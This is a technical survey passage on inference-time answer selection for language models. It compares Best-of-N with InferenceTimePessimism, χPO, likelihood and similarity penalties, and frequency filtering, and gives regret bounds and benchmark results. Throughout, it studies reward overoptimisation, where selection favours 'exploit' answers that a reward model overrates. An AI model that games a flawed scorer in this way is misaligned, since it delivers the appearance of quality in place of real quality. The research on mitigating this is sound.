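The same three inequalities as before show that a chooser that could search all policies for the highest lower bound would have regret of at most 2 · √( C(π*) · ε_RM² ). So in principle, the guarantee for this form of pessimism is within a factor of eight of the regret that no method can avoid.

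It is more convenient to subtract a multiple β of the divergence than to subtract the square root. For every β > 0,

√C(π) · ε_RM ≤ β · C(π) + ε_RM² / (4β),

and the last term is the same for every policy. Maximising E_π[r̂] − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) therefore still maximises a lower bound on true reward, which is why a penalty on divergence counts as pessimism. Huang and colleagues turned this objective into a sampling algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, in their 2025 paper on Best-of-N.

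### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Most alignment training subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence instead, which understates large departures on rare answers. Consider two policies. The first samples from the best 0.2% of the base model's answers, making each of them 500 times as likely as under the base model. The second spends half its time on a single exploit with a base probability of one in a million, and otherwise samples from the remaining answers as the base model would. Both have a KL divergence of log 500, about 6.2, so a KL penalty treats them equally. But their coverage coefficients are 500 and about 250,000. If ε_RM² is one in a million, the score's average error is at most about 0.02 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second.

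Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, studied this weakness in training, where the whole policy changes. They attribute at least the statistical part of overoptimisation to existing algorithms wasting information in the comparisons, rather than to the comparisons containing too little information. Collecting fresh feedback on the model's new answers also reduces overoptimisation, for the same reason that optimism works online, but they note that this is expensive and often impractical.

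Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that, at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, an answer's reward equals β · log z plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. DPO can therefore use the policy's log-ratios in place of scores in the loss for training a reward model.

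χPO replaces log z with z + log z. The added z comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty that the method retains, because the chi-squared penalty alone does not meet the usual conditions for substituting a policy for a reward. The change is one line of code, but its effect on rare answers is large. With β = 0.1, take an answer whose estimated reward is 1 higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same. Under the logarithm, its probability can rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under z + log z, the factor is about 9.

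Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on the coverage coefficient of the comparator policy. For algorithms without pessimism, it typically depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could learn. Since the reference policy has a coefficient of 1, the guarantee implies that χPO never ends up much worse than the model it started from. They also show that a rival remedy, adding ordinary supervised training to DPO's objective, lacks such a guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is not the case for language models.

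These results concern guarantees, so KL-penalised training may still work on some problems. The χPO guarantee assumes that a single reward explains people's preferences, which is false if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For general preferences, which can include such cycles, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage.

### When optimism does equally well

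Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether worst-case analysis favours pessimism at all. They study choices among k options with a fixed number of trials n_i for each, and rules that pick the highest value of

μ̂_i + α / √n_i.

A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy and a positive α is optimistic. Provably, no rule can have a worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of trials for any option. Every rule in the family with α in a suitable range around zero provably reaches this limit up to a logarithmic factor, so optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are all optimal by this standard.

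For example, one trial can't settle whether option B is better than option A. The worst case for the pessimistic rule is that B is excellent, while the worst case for the other rules is that B is poor.

Comparing rules problem by problem does not identify a best one either. Xiao and colleagues show that for any rule, there is a problem where its regret is arbitrarily many times that of another worst-case-optimal rule. A rule that favours one option almost never errs on problems where that option is better, so a balanced rule's occasional errors there give it far more regret by comparison.

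Pessimism does better than optimism when the data cover at least one good option. This condition is easier to meet than the one that favors optimism, which is that the data cover all the bad options well and none of the good ones. Suppose there are ten options, and a random five of them have unlimited trials while the others have one each. With a probability of at least 99.6%, the upper bound on regret is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one. With only two options, the guaranteed probability is at most 50%. Simulations of actual regret showed the same trend, with the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule did best approaching 100% as the number of options grew.

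The rules differ when their regret is compared with how hard it is to predict the best option's value. Xiao and colleagues measure that difficulty by the error of a good estimator that already knows which option is best. On every problem, the pessimistic rule's regret is at most this error times a constant and a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit, since they can choose a poorly tested bad option even when the best option's value is easy to predict. This is another form of the 2 · b(a*) bound, and it favours pessimism only for someone who cares most about problems where the data are informative about the best option.

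Xiao and colleagues' result is compatible with the optimality proofs of Rashidinejad and colleagues because the two consider different worst cases. Rashidinejad and colleagues include only problems where the data cover the best option to a given degree, while Xiao and colleagues also include problems where the best option has hardly been tried. The lower bound for inference-time methods also fixes the comparator's coverage, so it gives no reason to expect pessimism to find excellent answers that the base model almost never produces.

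In the three-answer example, choosing the good answer over the top-scoring one gains 0.8 if the top-scoring answer is worthless and loses 0.2 if it deserves its score of 1.0. Caution is therefore better on average when the chance that the top-scoring answer is worthless exceeds 20%. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty on the whole distribution is too conservative in practice, because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them. They instead subtract a separate margin from each answer's score, as in the two-option case. There are no trial counts to set that margin, so they need another measure of uncertainty, such as the prediction error of a network trained on typical answers. Other methods use disagreement among several reward models.

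## InferenceTimePessimism: selection with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to split the two jobs that N does in Best-of-N. N now sets only how many answers the rule samples, and a second number, β, sets how strongly it favours high scores. The rule picks among sampled answers at random, with odds that rise with the score. It aims at the policy π that maximises

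E_π[ r̂ ] − (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the penalised objective from offline reinforcement learning, with β/2 in place of β because Huang and colleagues define the divergence with a factor of one half. A large β keeps π close to the base model, while a small β makes π depend mostly on the scores.

### A cut-off and a straight line

Call the ratio π/π_ref an answer's boost, z. Shifting a little probability onto an answer raises the expected score in proportion to r̂ and raises the penalty in proportion to β · (z − 1). At the optimum, no shift from one answer to another can help, so r̂ − βz must have the same value, λ, for every answer that π ever gives. Solving for z gives

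π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max( 0, (r̂(x, y) − λ) / β ).

Answers that score λ or less get no probability, and above λ the multiplier on the base model's probability rises linearly with the score. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the average of max(0, r̂ − λ) over the base model's answers must equal β, which determines λ. A smaller β therefore gives a higher λ.

Here is the resulting policy in the three-answer example for several values of β.

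| β | Cut-off λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected true reward | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.041 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.2% | 0.475 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.406 | 0% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.788 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 0.604 | 0% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.784 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.792 | 0% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0.634 | 208 |
| 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |

At β = 0.4, the policy is barely better than a single draw from the base model, which has an expected true reward of 0.44. Around β = 0.04, the cut-off rises above the ordinary answer's score, and the expected true reward peaks at 0.788, compared with 0.763 for Best-of-N at its best N. If β is far too small, the cut-off rises above the good answer's score too, and the policy can select only the exploit.

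The algorithm doesn't have to compute the factor π_ref(y | x) in the formula. Sampling from the base model supplies it, because an answer with probability p makes up a share p of the draws on average. The rest of the formula depends only on the score, so two answers with the same score get the same boost, however much their likelihoods differ. The sample-and-evaluate framework would provide each answer's likelihood, but the algorithm doesn't use it. Sriraman and Block describe the method as penalising candidates that are unlikely under the base model, which is true of the objective but not of the boost.

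Rarity matters because the boost has a limit. The cut-off is never lower than the base model's mean score minus β, so with scores between 0 and 1 no boost can exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 51 at β = 0.02. If one draw in a million is an exploit, at most 51 outputs in a million are exploits, however many samples the rule takes. Best-of-N would almost always return the exploit once N reached several million. The limit also keeps an excellent answer very rare if the base model gives it only once in a million draws.

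### Running the rule on real samples

The exact λ depends on the base model's whole distribution of scores, so the algorithm estimates it from N draws. It begins by keeping every draw and setting λ to the mean score minus β. If this is not below the lowest score, it drops the draws with the lowest score and recalculates λ as

( sum of the kept scores / N − β ) / (share of draws kept),

repeating until λ is below every score that remains. Sorting the scores takes most of the work, about N log N steps.

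Suppose that 100 draws in the three-answer example contain 89 ordinary answers, 10 good ones and one exploit, with β = 0.02. The mean score is 0.446, so the first attempt gives λ = 0.426. The ordinary answers drop out because their score, 0.4, is below λ. The scores of the remaining 11 answers add up to 9, so the second attempt gives λ = (0.09 − 0.02) / 0.11, or about 0.636. The good answers and the exploit all score above this, so the search stops.

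The algorithm then draws a fresh set of answers and goes through them in order, accepting each with probability z/M. The cap M is the boost that the highest possible score would receive. With scores up to 1, it equals (1 − λ)/β, so β cancels and the acceptance probability is

(r̂ − λ) / (1 − λ)

for any score above λ, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.636, an exploit always passes, a good answer passes 45% of the time, and an ordinary answer never does. The first answer to pass is the output. If all N fail, the algorithm returns one more draw from the base model without testing it.

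It takes M draws on average to get an acceptance, which gives the last column of the table, but M draws are often too few. At β = 0.02, 20 draws all fail about 35% of the time, and it takes about 89 draws to bring that below 1%.

Huang and colleagues reused the same sample for both steps in their experiments. With the 100 draws above, in random order, the rule would then return the exploit about one time in five, while Best-of-N would return it every time.

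### Why not a KL penalty?

With a KL penalty, the same derivation makes the boost proportional to exp(r̂/β) instead of linear in r̂. In the three-answer example, this policy's expected true reward peaks at about 0.703, when β ≈ 0.09. It then gives the good answer 83% of the time, an ordinary answer 9% of the time and the exploit 8% of the time. Even Best-of-N has a higher expected true reward when N is tuned.

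The problem with the exponential is that it applies the same multiplier to all score gaps of equal size. Ordinary answers score 0.4 below the good one, and the exploit scores 0.2 above it. To outweigh the many ordinary answers, the KL policy raises the good answer's probability relative to theirs by a factor of about 85. Half the score gap gives the square root of that factor, so the exploit's probability relative to the good answer rises by a factor of about nine. At β = 0.04, the chi-squared policy removes the ordinary answers entirely while raising the exploit's probability relative to the good answer by a factor of only 1.5.

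The KL version can also take many more draws to sample. Rejection sampling needs a number of draws proportional to the largest boost, which can approach e^(1/β) when high-scoring answers are rare. At β = 0.05 that limit is about 485 million, compared with 21 for the chi-squared policy. The same β does not mean the same degree of caution under the two penalties, but the KL limit grows much faster as β shrinks. Halving β squares the KL limit and roughly doubles the chi-squared one. In the three-answer example, the KL policy needs only about 77 draws at its best β because the exploit is not rare enough to get the full boost. Huang and colleagues also cite the earlier χPO work, which showed that a KL-regularised policy can miss the optimal guarantee for every choice of β.

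### The regret guarantee

For rewards between 0 and 1 and any β > 0, Huang and colleagues prove that if N is at least a constant times (1/β) · log(1/(β · ε_RM)), the regret is at most a constant times

√( C · ε_RM² ) + β · C + ε_RM² / β,

where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient. The proof goes from the comparator's true reward to the algorithm's true reward in four steps.

The scorer may underrate the comparator's answers, but the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the previous section implies that the comparator's score is at most √(C · ε_RM²) below its true reward.

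The next step compares the comparator's score with that of the target policy π. Since π maximises the penalised score, the comparator can have a higher score only if its penalty is also higher. The difference in scores is at most (β/2) · (C − C(π)), where C(π) is the target policy's own coverage coefficient. The term β · C therefore reflects the possible loss from penalising departures from the base model. With a larger β, the rule may fall further short of a comparator that departs far from that model.

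The true reward of π can be lower than its score by up to √(C(π) · ε_RM²), since π may put too much probability on overrated answers. This gap is at most (β/2) · C(π) + ε_RM²/(2β), and the C(π) term cancels with the penalty already subtracted from the score. The remaining loss from overrated answers is at most ε_RM²/β, which, unlike the corresponding term for Best-of-N, does not depend on N.

The algorithm only approximates π, because it estimates λ and may run out of draws. With enough samples, the approximation adds a term of order ε_RM and makes the constants somewhat worse.

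The last two terms of the bound are equal when β = √(ε_RM²/C), and the regret is then of order √(C · ε_RM²). This matches the lower bound for every method up to a constant factor. In the three-answer example, with C = 10 and ε_RM² = 0.001, the formula gives β = 0.01. The exact target policy then has a regret of 0.024, well below its bound of 0.2. The best β in this example is about four times larger, because the formula is designed to limit regret on worse problems too.

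### What the guarantee costs in samples

With the best β, the rule needs N of order √C / ε_RM, up to logarithmic factors. For example, if C = 10 and the scorer is good, with ε_RM² of one in a million, InferenceTimePessimism needs about 3,200 draws to guarantee a regret of about 0.003, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-N at its best N uses only about 460 draws, but its regret guarantee is about 0.022.

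Some of this sampling is unavoidable. The lower bound of about 1/N that limits Best-of-N with few samples applies to every method, for any N up to a constant times 1/ε_RM, so a method that reaches the floor on all problems needs at least about 1/ε_RM samples. The bound does not show that the algorithm's extra factor of √C is necessary.

### What "scaling-monotonic" promises

For a fixed β, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so drawing more samples cannot push performance below the level the bound guarantees. Huang and colleagues call an algorithm with this property scaling-monotonic. They note in a footnote that performance may still decline as N grows if the algorithm starts out better than its bound.

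In the three-answer example, this happens when β is 0.001 and the algorithm falls back on Best-of-N whenever the sampler accepts nothing, as it does in some of Huang and colleagues' experiments. With 38 draws, β is so small that the rule returns the same answer as Best-of-N, and the expected true reward is 0.763. As N grows, the sampler approaches the policy for β = 0.001 and the reward falls to 0.634. Huang and colleagues saw small dips of this kind at low β and attributed them to the fallback. They argue that the fallback is reasonable because it is used mostly when N is small, where Best-of-N is still fairly safe.

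The property also does not protect against a badly chosen β. At β = 0.0001 in the same example, the term ε_RM²/β equals 10. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a regret bound of 10 rules nothing out. The true reward tends to zero as N grows.

### Experiments on school and university problems

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of questions with checkable answers: GSM8K, the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice benchmark), and 512 problems from MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. They used four reward models, from OASST with 1.4 billion parameters to ARMO-RM, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each question and base model, they generated about 20,000 answers, then drew 50 random subsets of a given size N and ran both selection rules on each subset.

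One set of runs varied N on GSM8K with the OASST scorer. As N grew, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell, while that of InferenceTimePessimism, with a tuned β, kept rising. These runs used the fallback to Best-of-N, so at small N the two curves partly reflect the same method. The informative comparison is at large N, where only Best-of-N declines.

For their main tables, they fixed the budget at N = 8,192 and reported results for the best β they tried. The GSM8K results below are percentage changes from the base model's accuracy.

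| Base model | OASST, pessimism | OASST, Best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.87 | −5.61 | 12.44 | 13.12 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.25 | −3.06 | 4.79 | 5.87 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.20 | −4.35 | 29.66 | 30.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.15 | −12.10 | 53.19 | 63.69 |

With OASST, Best-of-N with 8,192 samples did worse than no selection for every base model. Pessimism avoided this loss but improved little on no selection, and for the two Phi models its gain was smaller than the margin of error. With ARMO-RM, Best-of-N outperformed pessimism for every base model. Most of these differences were small, but for Mistral-7B the gap was over ten points, with an uncertainty of less than two points on each figure.

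The other tasks show a similar split. Across all 44 combinations of task, base model and scorer in the tables, pessimism had the higher average in 28, Best-of-N had it in 15, and they tied in one. Pessimism led in 20 of 22 cases with the two smaller scorers, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences are not statistically significant.

The comparison also favours Huang and colleagues' method, because they tuned β but left N at 8,192, far beyond the point where Best-of-N with a weak scorer does best. It shows what happens in practice when someone draws many samples without knowing when to stop, but not that pessimism beats a tuned Best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly once N is tuned, as their theory predicts for answers that are simply right or wrong.

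Graded rewards would therefore be a better test, and the researchers tried this on a small scale. They took 128 questions from AlpacaEval-2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each selected answer was better than an ordinary answer from the same base model. The cost of judging limited them to five repetitions per question. The general trends resembled those on the other tasks, but the results were too noisy to show which of the two rules did better, so the evidence is weakest in the setting where the theory predicts the largest advantage.

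They also varied β for Mistral-7B. Over a fairly wide range of values, accuracy dropped less at large N than under Best-of-N, but preventing any drop usually took some tuning. The sampler also needed fewer draws to accept an answer when β was larger. That reduction matters less than it seems to, because these runs had already used all 8,192 samples to estimate λ.

### Is the rule too cautious?

Huang and colleagues raise this possibility. The penalty lowers reward estimates to guard against overrating, so if a scorer already underrates answers by a wide margin, the correction may go too far. In the Mistral-7B result with ARMO-RM, the penalty looks too strong, though the rule itself is not necessarily faulty. When β is less than 1/N of the gap between the two highest scores, only the top-scoring answer in the sample survives the cut-off, and InferenceTimePessimism with the fallback becomes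 Best-of-N. A small enough β should therefore have matched the 63.69%, so the values they tried probably did not go low enough for such a good scorer.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) makes the same criticism more broadly. It compares selection rules on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions, using the same four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. It reports that the chi-squared rule avoided reward hacking, but that both the score and the true reward of its selected answers levelled off early as N grew, even where the reward model was reliable enough to justify a less cautious choice.

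The rule should produce a plateau, and β determines its height. In the three-answer example, the expected true reward levels off at 0.475 for β = 0.4 and at 0.788 for β = 0.04. The criticism holds if the plateau stays low for every β, as it does with the formula that Hsu and colleagues analyse. They weight each answer by 1 + r̂/β and rescale the weights to add up to 1, whereas Huang and colleagues subtract a fitted cut-off. Without the cut-off, an answer that scores 0.4 keeps at least half the weight of one that scores 0.8, however small β is. In the three-answer example, the expected true reward for this version is at most about 0.472.

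Their theoretical argument against the rule uses the same formula. They show that its exposure to overrated answers stays bounded even as β approaches zero, which makes it safe but conservative. The original algorithm, by contrast, returns the exploit every time at β = 0.0001. Hsu and colleagues say their experiments use the rule they defined, so the missing cut-off may explain some of the early plateau. Their results are better evidence against score-proportional weighting than against InferenceTimePessimism.

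Sriraman and Block raise a different objection, even though Block co-wrote the original paper. They write that in practice an optimally tuned Best-of-N mostly outperformed the chi-squared rule, either giving better answers or needing fewer samples for equally good ones. They also prove that the rule can do badly when the goal is win rate.

Optimal tuning requires knowledge of the scorer's errors that a user lacks. The right β is also unknown, since its formula contains C and ε_RM, and Huang and colleagues found that tuning β matters for good performance. They recommend tuning only β and making N as large as the budget allows.

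In the made-up examples, β is easier to set than N. On the original prompt, Best-of-N earns at least 0.7 for N between about 15 and 133, a ninefold range. The chi-squared policy earns at least 0.7 for β between about 0.0017 and 0.054, a range of more than thirtyfold. A single β also transfers better to the harder prompt, where the good answer appears only once in 100 draws. With β = 0.0046, the policy earns 0.758 on the original prompt and 0.696 on the harder one, where Best-of-N earns at most 0.614 at any N.

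However, a β that works well on one prompt may not work on another. β = 0.02 works well on the easier prompt but gives a reward of only 0.471 on the harder one, less than the 0.507 from Best-of-N with N = 38. On the harder prompt, the cut-off falls just below the ordinary answer's score, so most outputs are ordinary. Finding β = 0.0046 required knowing the true rewards, and a developer would need a set of answers of known quality to do the same.

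## Penalties on likelihood, dissimilarity and low frequency

InferenceTimePessimism limits how far a high score can raise an answer's probability, but it does not measure how rare a particular answer is. Other rules penalise or discard rare answers, which they can identify by their probability under the base model, their similarity to the other samples, or the number of times they appear among the samples.

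### Adding the log-likelihood to the score

The simplest such rule returns the sampled answer with the highest value of

r̂(x, y) + β · log π_ref(y | x).

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) derives the likelihood penalty from the KL penalty used in alignment training. A policy that always returns the answer y has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(y | x) from the base model, so subtracting β times the divergence from the reward is the same as adding β times the log-likelihood. With β = 0 the rule is Best-of-N, and with a very large β it returns the most probable answer in the sample.

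In the three-answer example, the good answer is 100 times as likely as the exploit and scores 0.2 less, so it beats the exploit when β · log 100 exceeds 0.2, or when β is above about 0.043. The ordinary answer is about nine times as likely as the good one and scores 0.4 less, so the good answer beats it only when β is below about 0.182. At β = 0.1, the good answer ranks first and the exploit last. The expected true reward is 0.793 with 38 draws and approaches 0.8 as N grows. The KL-penalised policy in the previous section peaked at 0.703 because it spread its output over all three answers, whereas this rule always returns the top-ranked answer among its draws.

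The range of β that works shrinks quickly as good answers become rarer. On the harder prompt, where the good answer appears once in 100 draws, β has to lie between 0.0869 and 0.0871. If the good answer were slightly rarer, no β would work. The logarithm is again too weak, since it penalizes an exploit ten times rarer than the good answer by only 2.3β more. Subtracting the chi-squared margin, ε_RM/√p, would still rank the good answer first, with a score of 0.48 against 0.37 for the ordinary answer and 0 for the exploit.

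### Why long answers lose

These calculations treat each row of the table as one answer, but the log-likelihood in the formula is computed for a single text and falls with every token added. If each token has a probability of one half, a 100-token answer has a log-likelihood of about −69 and a 200-token answer about −139. At β = 0.1, the longer answer loses an extra 6.9 points, when scores only range from 0 to 1.

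Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 answers to a question about actors who started on Broadway, and the KL divergence of individual answers ranged from 627 to 5,870. Even with β = 0.0001, the penalties at the two extremes would differ by about 0.5.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, measured how an answer's probability relates to its length and quality. They sampled 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using prompts from AlpacaFarm and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets. The correlation between probability and length ranged from −0.92 to −0.85. The correlation between probability and quality, as judged by a stronger reward model called Eurus, was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm and close to zero on the other two sets.

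They then compared several selection rules with Best-of-N, using five scorers, and used Eurus to judge which selected answer was better. They tuned β on separate prompts, trying values from 0.0001 to 20. For the likelihood penalty, the tuned value was 0.0001, the weakest penalty they tried, in all 15 combinations of scorer and dataset. Its win rate against Best-of-N was below 50% in 11 of these combinations and never above 50%. With the two scorers from the SHP family, it did worse than picking an answer at random on every dataset. Jinnai and colleagues had reported a marginal improvement over Best-of-N from the same penalty.

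Ichihara and colleagues also studied a randomised version, which samples from the KL-penalised policy, because it has a guarantee. It maximises the expected reward under the worst error that an adversary could introduce, provided that the errors ΔR satisfy

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( ΔR(x, y) / β ) ≤ 1.

A scorer can then overrate an answer of probability p by at most β · log(1/p), which equals the likelihood penalty. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that a scorer's possible error grows with the negative log-likelihood, and so largely with length. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether their scorers' errors stayed within this bound, and they suspect that some did not. The randomised version had a lower win rate than random selection in 10 of the 15 cases.

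Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens would remove the effect of length alone, so the 100-token and 200-token answers above would both get −0.69. But a short strange passage barely changes the average of a long text. If ten tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, replace ten of the ordinary ones, the average falls by 0.31 in a 200-token answer but by only 0.06 in a 1,000-token answer. Predictable padding would raise the average, so a long exploit could avoid the penalty. The normalised figure also no longer equals a KL divergence, so the argument about adversarial errors does not carry over.

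Ichihara and colleagues tried a blunter penalty, subtracting β/|y| from the score, where |y| is the number of tokens. This ignores likelihood and favours longer answers. At β = 20, a 20-token answer loses 1 point and a 200-token answer loses 0.1. The rule scored at least 50% against Best-of-N in 14 of the 15 cases and 49.9% in the other. That is a better record than the likelihood penalty's, but it is poor evidence for pessimism. Eurus may reward length as human raters do, or it may have a length bias they don't share, and these results don't show which.

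### Staying close to the other samples

Jinnai and colleagues' main proposal, MBR-BoN, replaces the likelihood with resemblance. It returns the answer with the highest value of

r̂(x, y) + β · (1/N) · Σ_{y′} U(y, y′),

where the sum runs over all N samples and U measures how similar two answers are. The second term on its own is the objective of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older method from machine translation that picks the most central candidate. For U, the researchers used the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning.

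The term is also a distance between policies. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other, with each amount moved weighted by the dissimilarity between the two answers. If one distribution puts everything on a single answer y and the other puts 1/N on each of N samples, the only way is to move 1/N from y to each sample, so the distance is the average dissimilarity between y and the samples. Maximising average similarity is therefore the same as minimising the Wasserstein distance between "always y" and the observed sample.

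Unlike the KL divergence, this distance depends on meaning. A KL calculation treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as unrelated outcomes, but they are nearly identical under this distance. On AlpacaFarm, the MBR term had a correlation of −0.85 with an answer's distance from the centre of the sample, measured along the embeddings' ten main directions of variation. The log-likelihood's correlation with distance from the centre was only about 0.08. The first correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests because the term and the distance come from the same embeddings, but the second shows that likelihood is a poor measure of how unusual an answer's content is.

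The number of pairwise comparisons between samples grows with N², from about 8,100 at N = 128 to 33.6 million at N = 8,192. At N = 128, generating the answers took 134 seconds on one graphics card, and calculating their similarities took 2 seconds. For cosine similarity, a program can avoid the quadratic growth by scaling every embedding to length one, averaging them once, and taking each answer's dot product with the average, which gives the same result.

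Jinnai and colleagues report that MBR-BoN beat both Best-of-N and plain MBR decoding in most of their settings, with up to 128 samples and Eurus as the judge. Ten prompts with known quality were enough to find a β with which MBR-BoN outperformed Best-of-N. They also used MBR-BoN to choose the preferred answers in DPO training data, and the resulting models scored higher than models trained on answers selected by Best-of-N.

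Ichihara and colleagues' results show where the advantage comes from. The table gives win rates against Best-of-N for seven of their 15 cases, in percent, with ties counted as half a win. The second column gives the rank correlation between the scorer and Eurus.

| Dataset and scorer | Correlation | Likelihood | MBR-BoN | Length | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 52.7 |
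| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 40.4 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 46.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, SHP-Large | 0.29 | 26.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 30.3 |
| Harmlessness, OASST | 0.37 | 48.2 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 26.7 |
| Helpfulness, OASST | 0.39 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 23.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 3.0 |
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 0.8 |

MBR-BoN's two large wins are on harmlessness prompts where the scorer was nearly useless. In the first row, even a random answer beat Best-of-N, and MBR decoding, which uses no scorer, beat it 57.4% of the time. In the other 13 cases, MBR-BoN's win rate was between 49.0% and 52.5%. With 805 or 1,000 prompts per dataset, a margin of a point or two could be chance unless most comparisons were ties. With the most accurate scorer, RM-Mistral-7B, MBR-BoN gained nothing on any dataset. Jinnai and colleagues found the same pattern when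 they trained their own scorers. With 4,000 clean comparisons, Best-of-N did as well as MBR-BoN.

MBR-BoN can catch an exploit only if the exploit differs in meaning from the other samples. In the three-answer example, 1,000 draws are expected to contain 899 ordinary answers, 100 good ones and one exploit. If ordinary and good answers have a similarity of 0.8, and the exploit is off-topic with a similarity of 0.3 to both, the good answer wins for any β between about 0.39 and 2.5. But if the exploit is an ordinary answer rewritten in a confident tone, with a similarity of 0.95 to ordinary answers and 0.8 to good ones, its average similarity is 0.94, against 0.82 for the good answer. The exploit then receives a smaller penalty than the good answer, which can't win at any β.

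### Discarding answers that rarely appear

*Best-of-Majority* filters answers by frequency. The algorithm draws N answers, discards any that make up less than a share α of the sample, and returns the k highest-scoring answers that remain. Its performance is measured by the best of those k.

In the three-answer example with 1,000 draws and a threshold of 1%, an answer has to appear at least ten times. The good answer appears about 100 times and the exploit about once, so the filter almost always removes the exploit and the rule returns the good answer. With 100 draws the same threshold does nothing, because a single appearance makes up 1% of the sample. With 500 draws the exploit must appear at least five times to pass, which happens in about one in 6,000 such samples.

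A single threshold also works on both made-up prompts. With α = 0.5% and 1,000 draws, the expected true reward is 0.797 on the original prompt and 0.786 on the harder one. The chi-squared rule with a single β reached 0.758 and 0.696. The frequency rule does better here because the exploit is at least ten times rarer than the good answer in both examples, so a wide range of thresholds would separate them.

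The theory assumes that each prompt has one best answer, with a true reward of 1. Always returning it has coverage C = 1/π_ref(y*), where y* is that answer. With α = 3/(4C), the regret is at most

ε_opt + O( √( C · ε_RM² / k ) ) + O( C · e^(−N/(32C)) ),

where ε_opt is the scorer's error on the best answer.

With enough draws, the best answer passes the filter, and every other answer that passes has a probability of at least 1/(4C). The last term covers the chance that the sample frequencies are misleading. If the best answer is among the k returned, there is no regret. Otherwise, all k scored at least as high as the best answer, so each falls short of it by at most ε_opt plus the scorer's error on the returned answer. The squared errors of the k answers, weighted by their probabilities, sum to at most ε_RM², so the smallest error is at most 2 · √( C · ε_RM² / k ).

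When C is at least 2k, the paper proves a lower bound of the same order for every method. The regret of Best-of-N can be of order √( N · ε_RM² / k ), which grows with N until it reaches a constant. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answers, can fail badly even with a perfect scorer, because several wrong answers may each be more common than the right one.

The number of draws needed is C times a logarithmic factor, far fewer than the √C / ε_RM that InferenceTimePessimism may need with a very accurate scorer. The assumption of one best answer makes this possible by making the two coverage coefficients equal. In that case, a tuned Best-of-N is also nearly optimal for k = 1. Unlike Best-of-N, the filter protects against too large an N. Its threshold depends only on how common the good answer is, whereas the best β for the chi-squared rule also depends on the scorer's error.

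The experiments used Qwen3-4B to generate answers to mathematics problems and AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter model, to score the answers. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems solved with 500 samples each.

| Threshold α | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Best-of-N) | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| 0.003 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| 0.005 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| 0.011 | 86.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
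| 0.015 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| Majority voting | 86.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |

At k = 1, a threshold of 0.003 removes only answers that appear once in 500 draws, and this alone adds 2.4 points. Majority voting, which uses no scorer, achieves most of the total gain and comes within a point of the best threshold, or five problems out of 500. At k = 10, the choice of rule hardly matters. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, Best-of-N's accuracy tended to fall as N rose from 100 to 2,000, while the filtered rule's accuracy stayed steady and was higher from N = 200 upwards.

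### Only matching answers can be counted

The mathematics experiments counted final answers, treating equivalent expressions as the same. A sample of 500 essays would contain 500 different texts, each with a frequency of 0.2%, so a threshold would discard all of them if it were above 0.2% and keep all of them otherwise. Applying the rule therefore requires a way to tell whether two texts give the same answer, which is easy for a final number but hard for advice or a summary.

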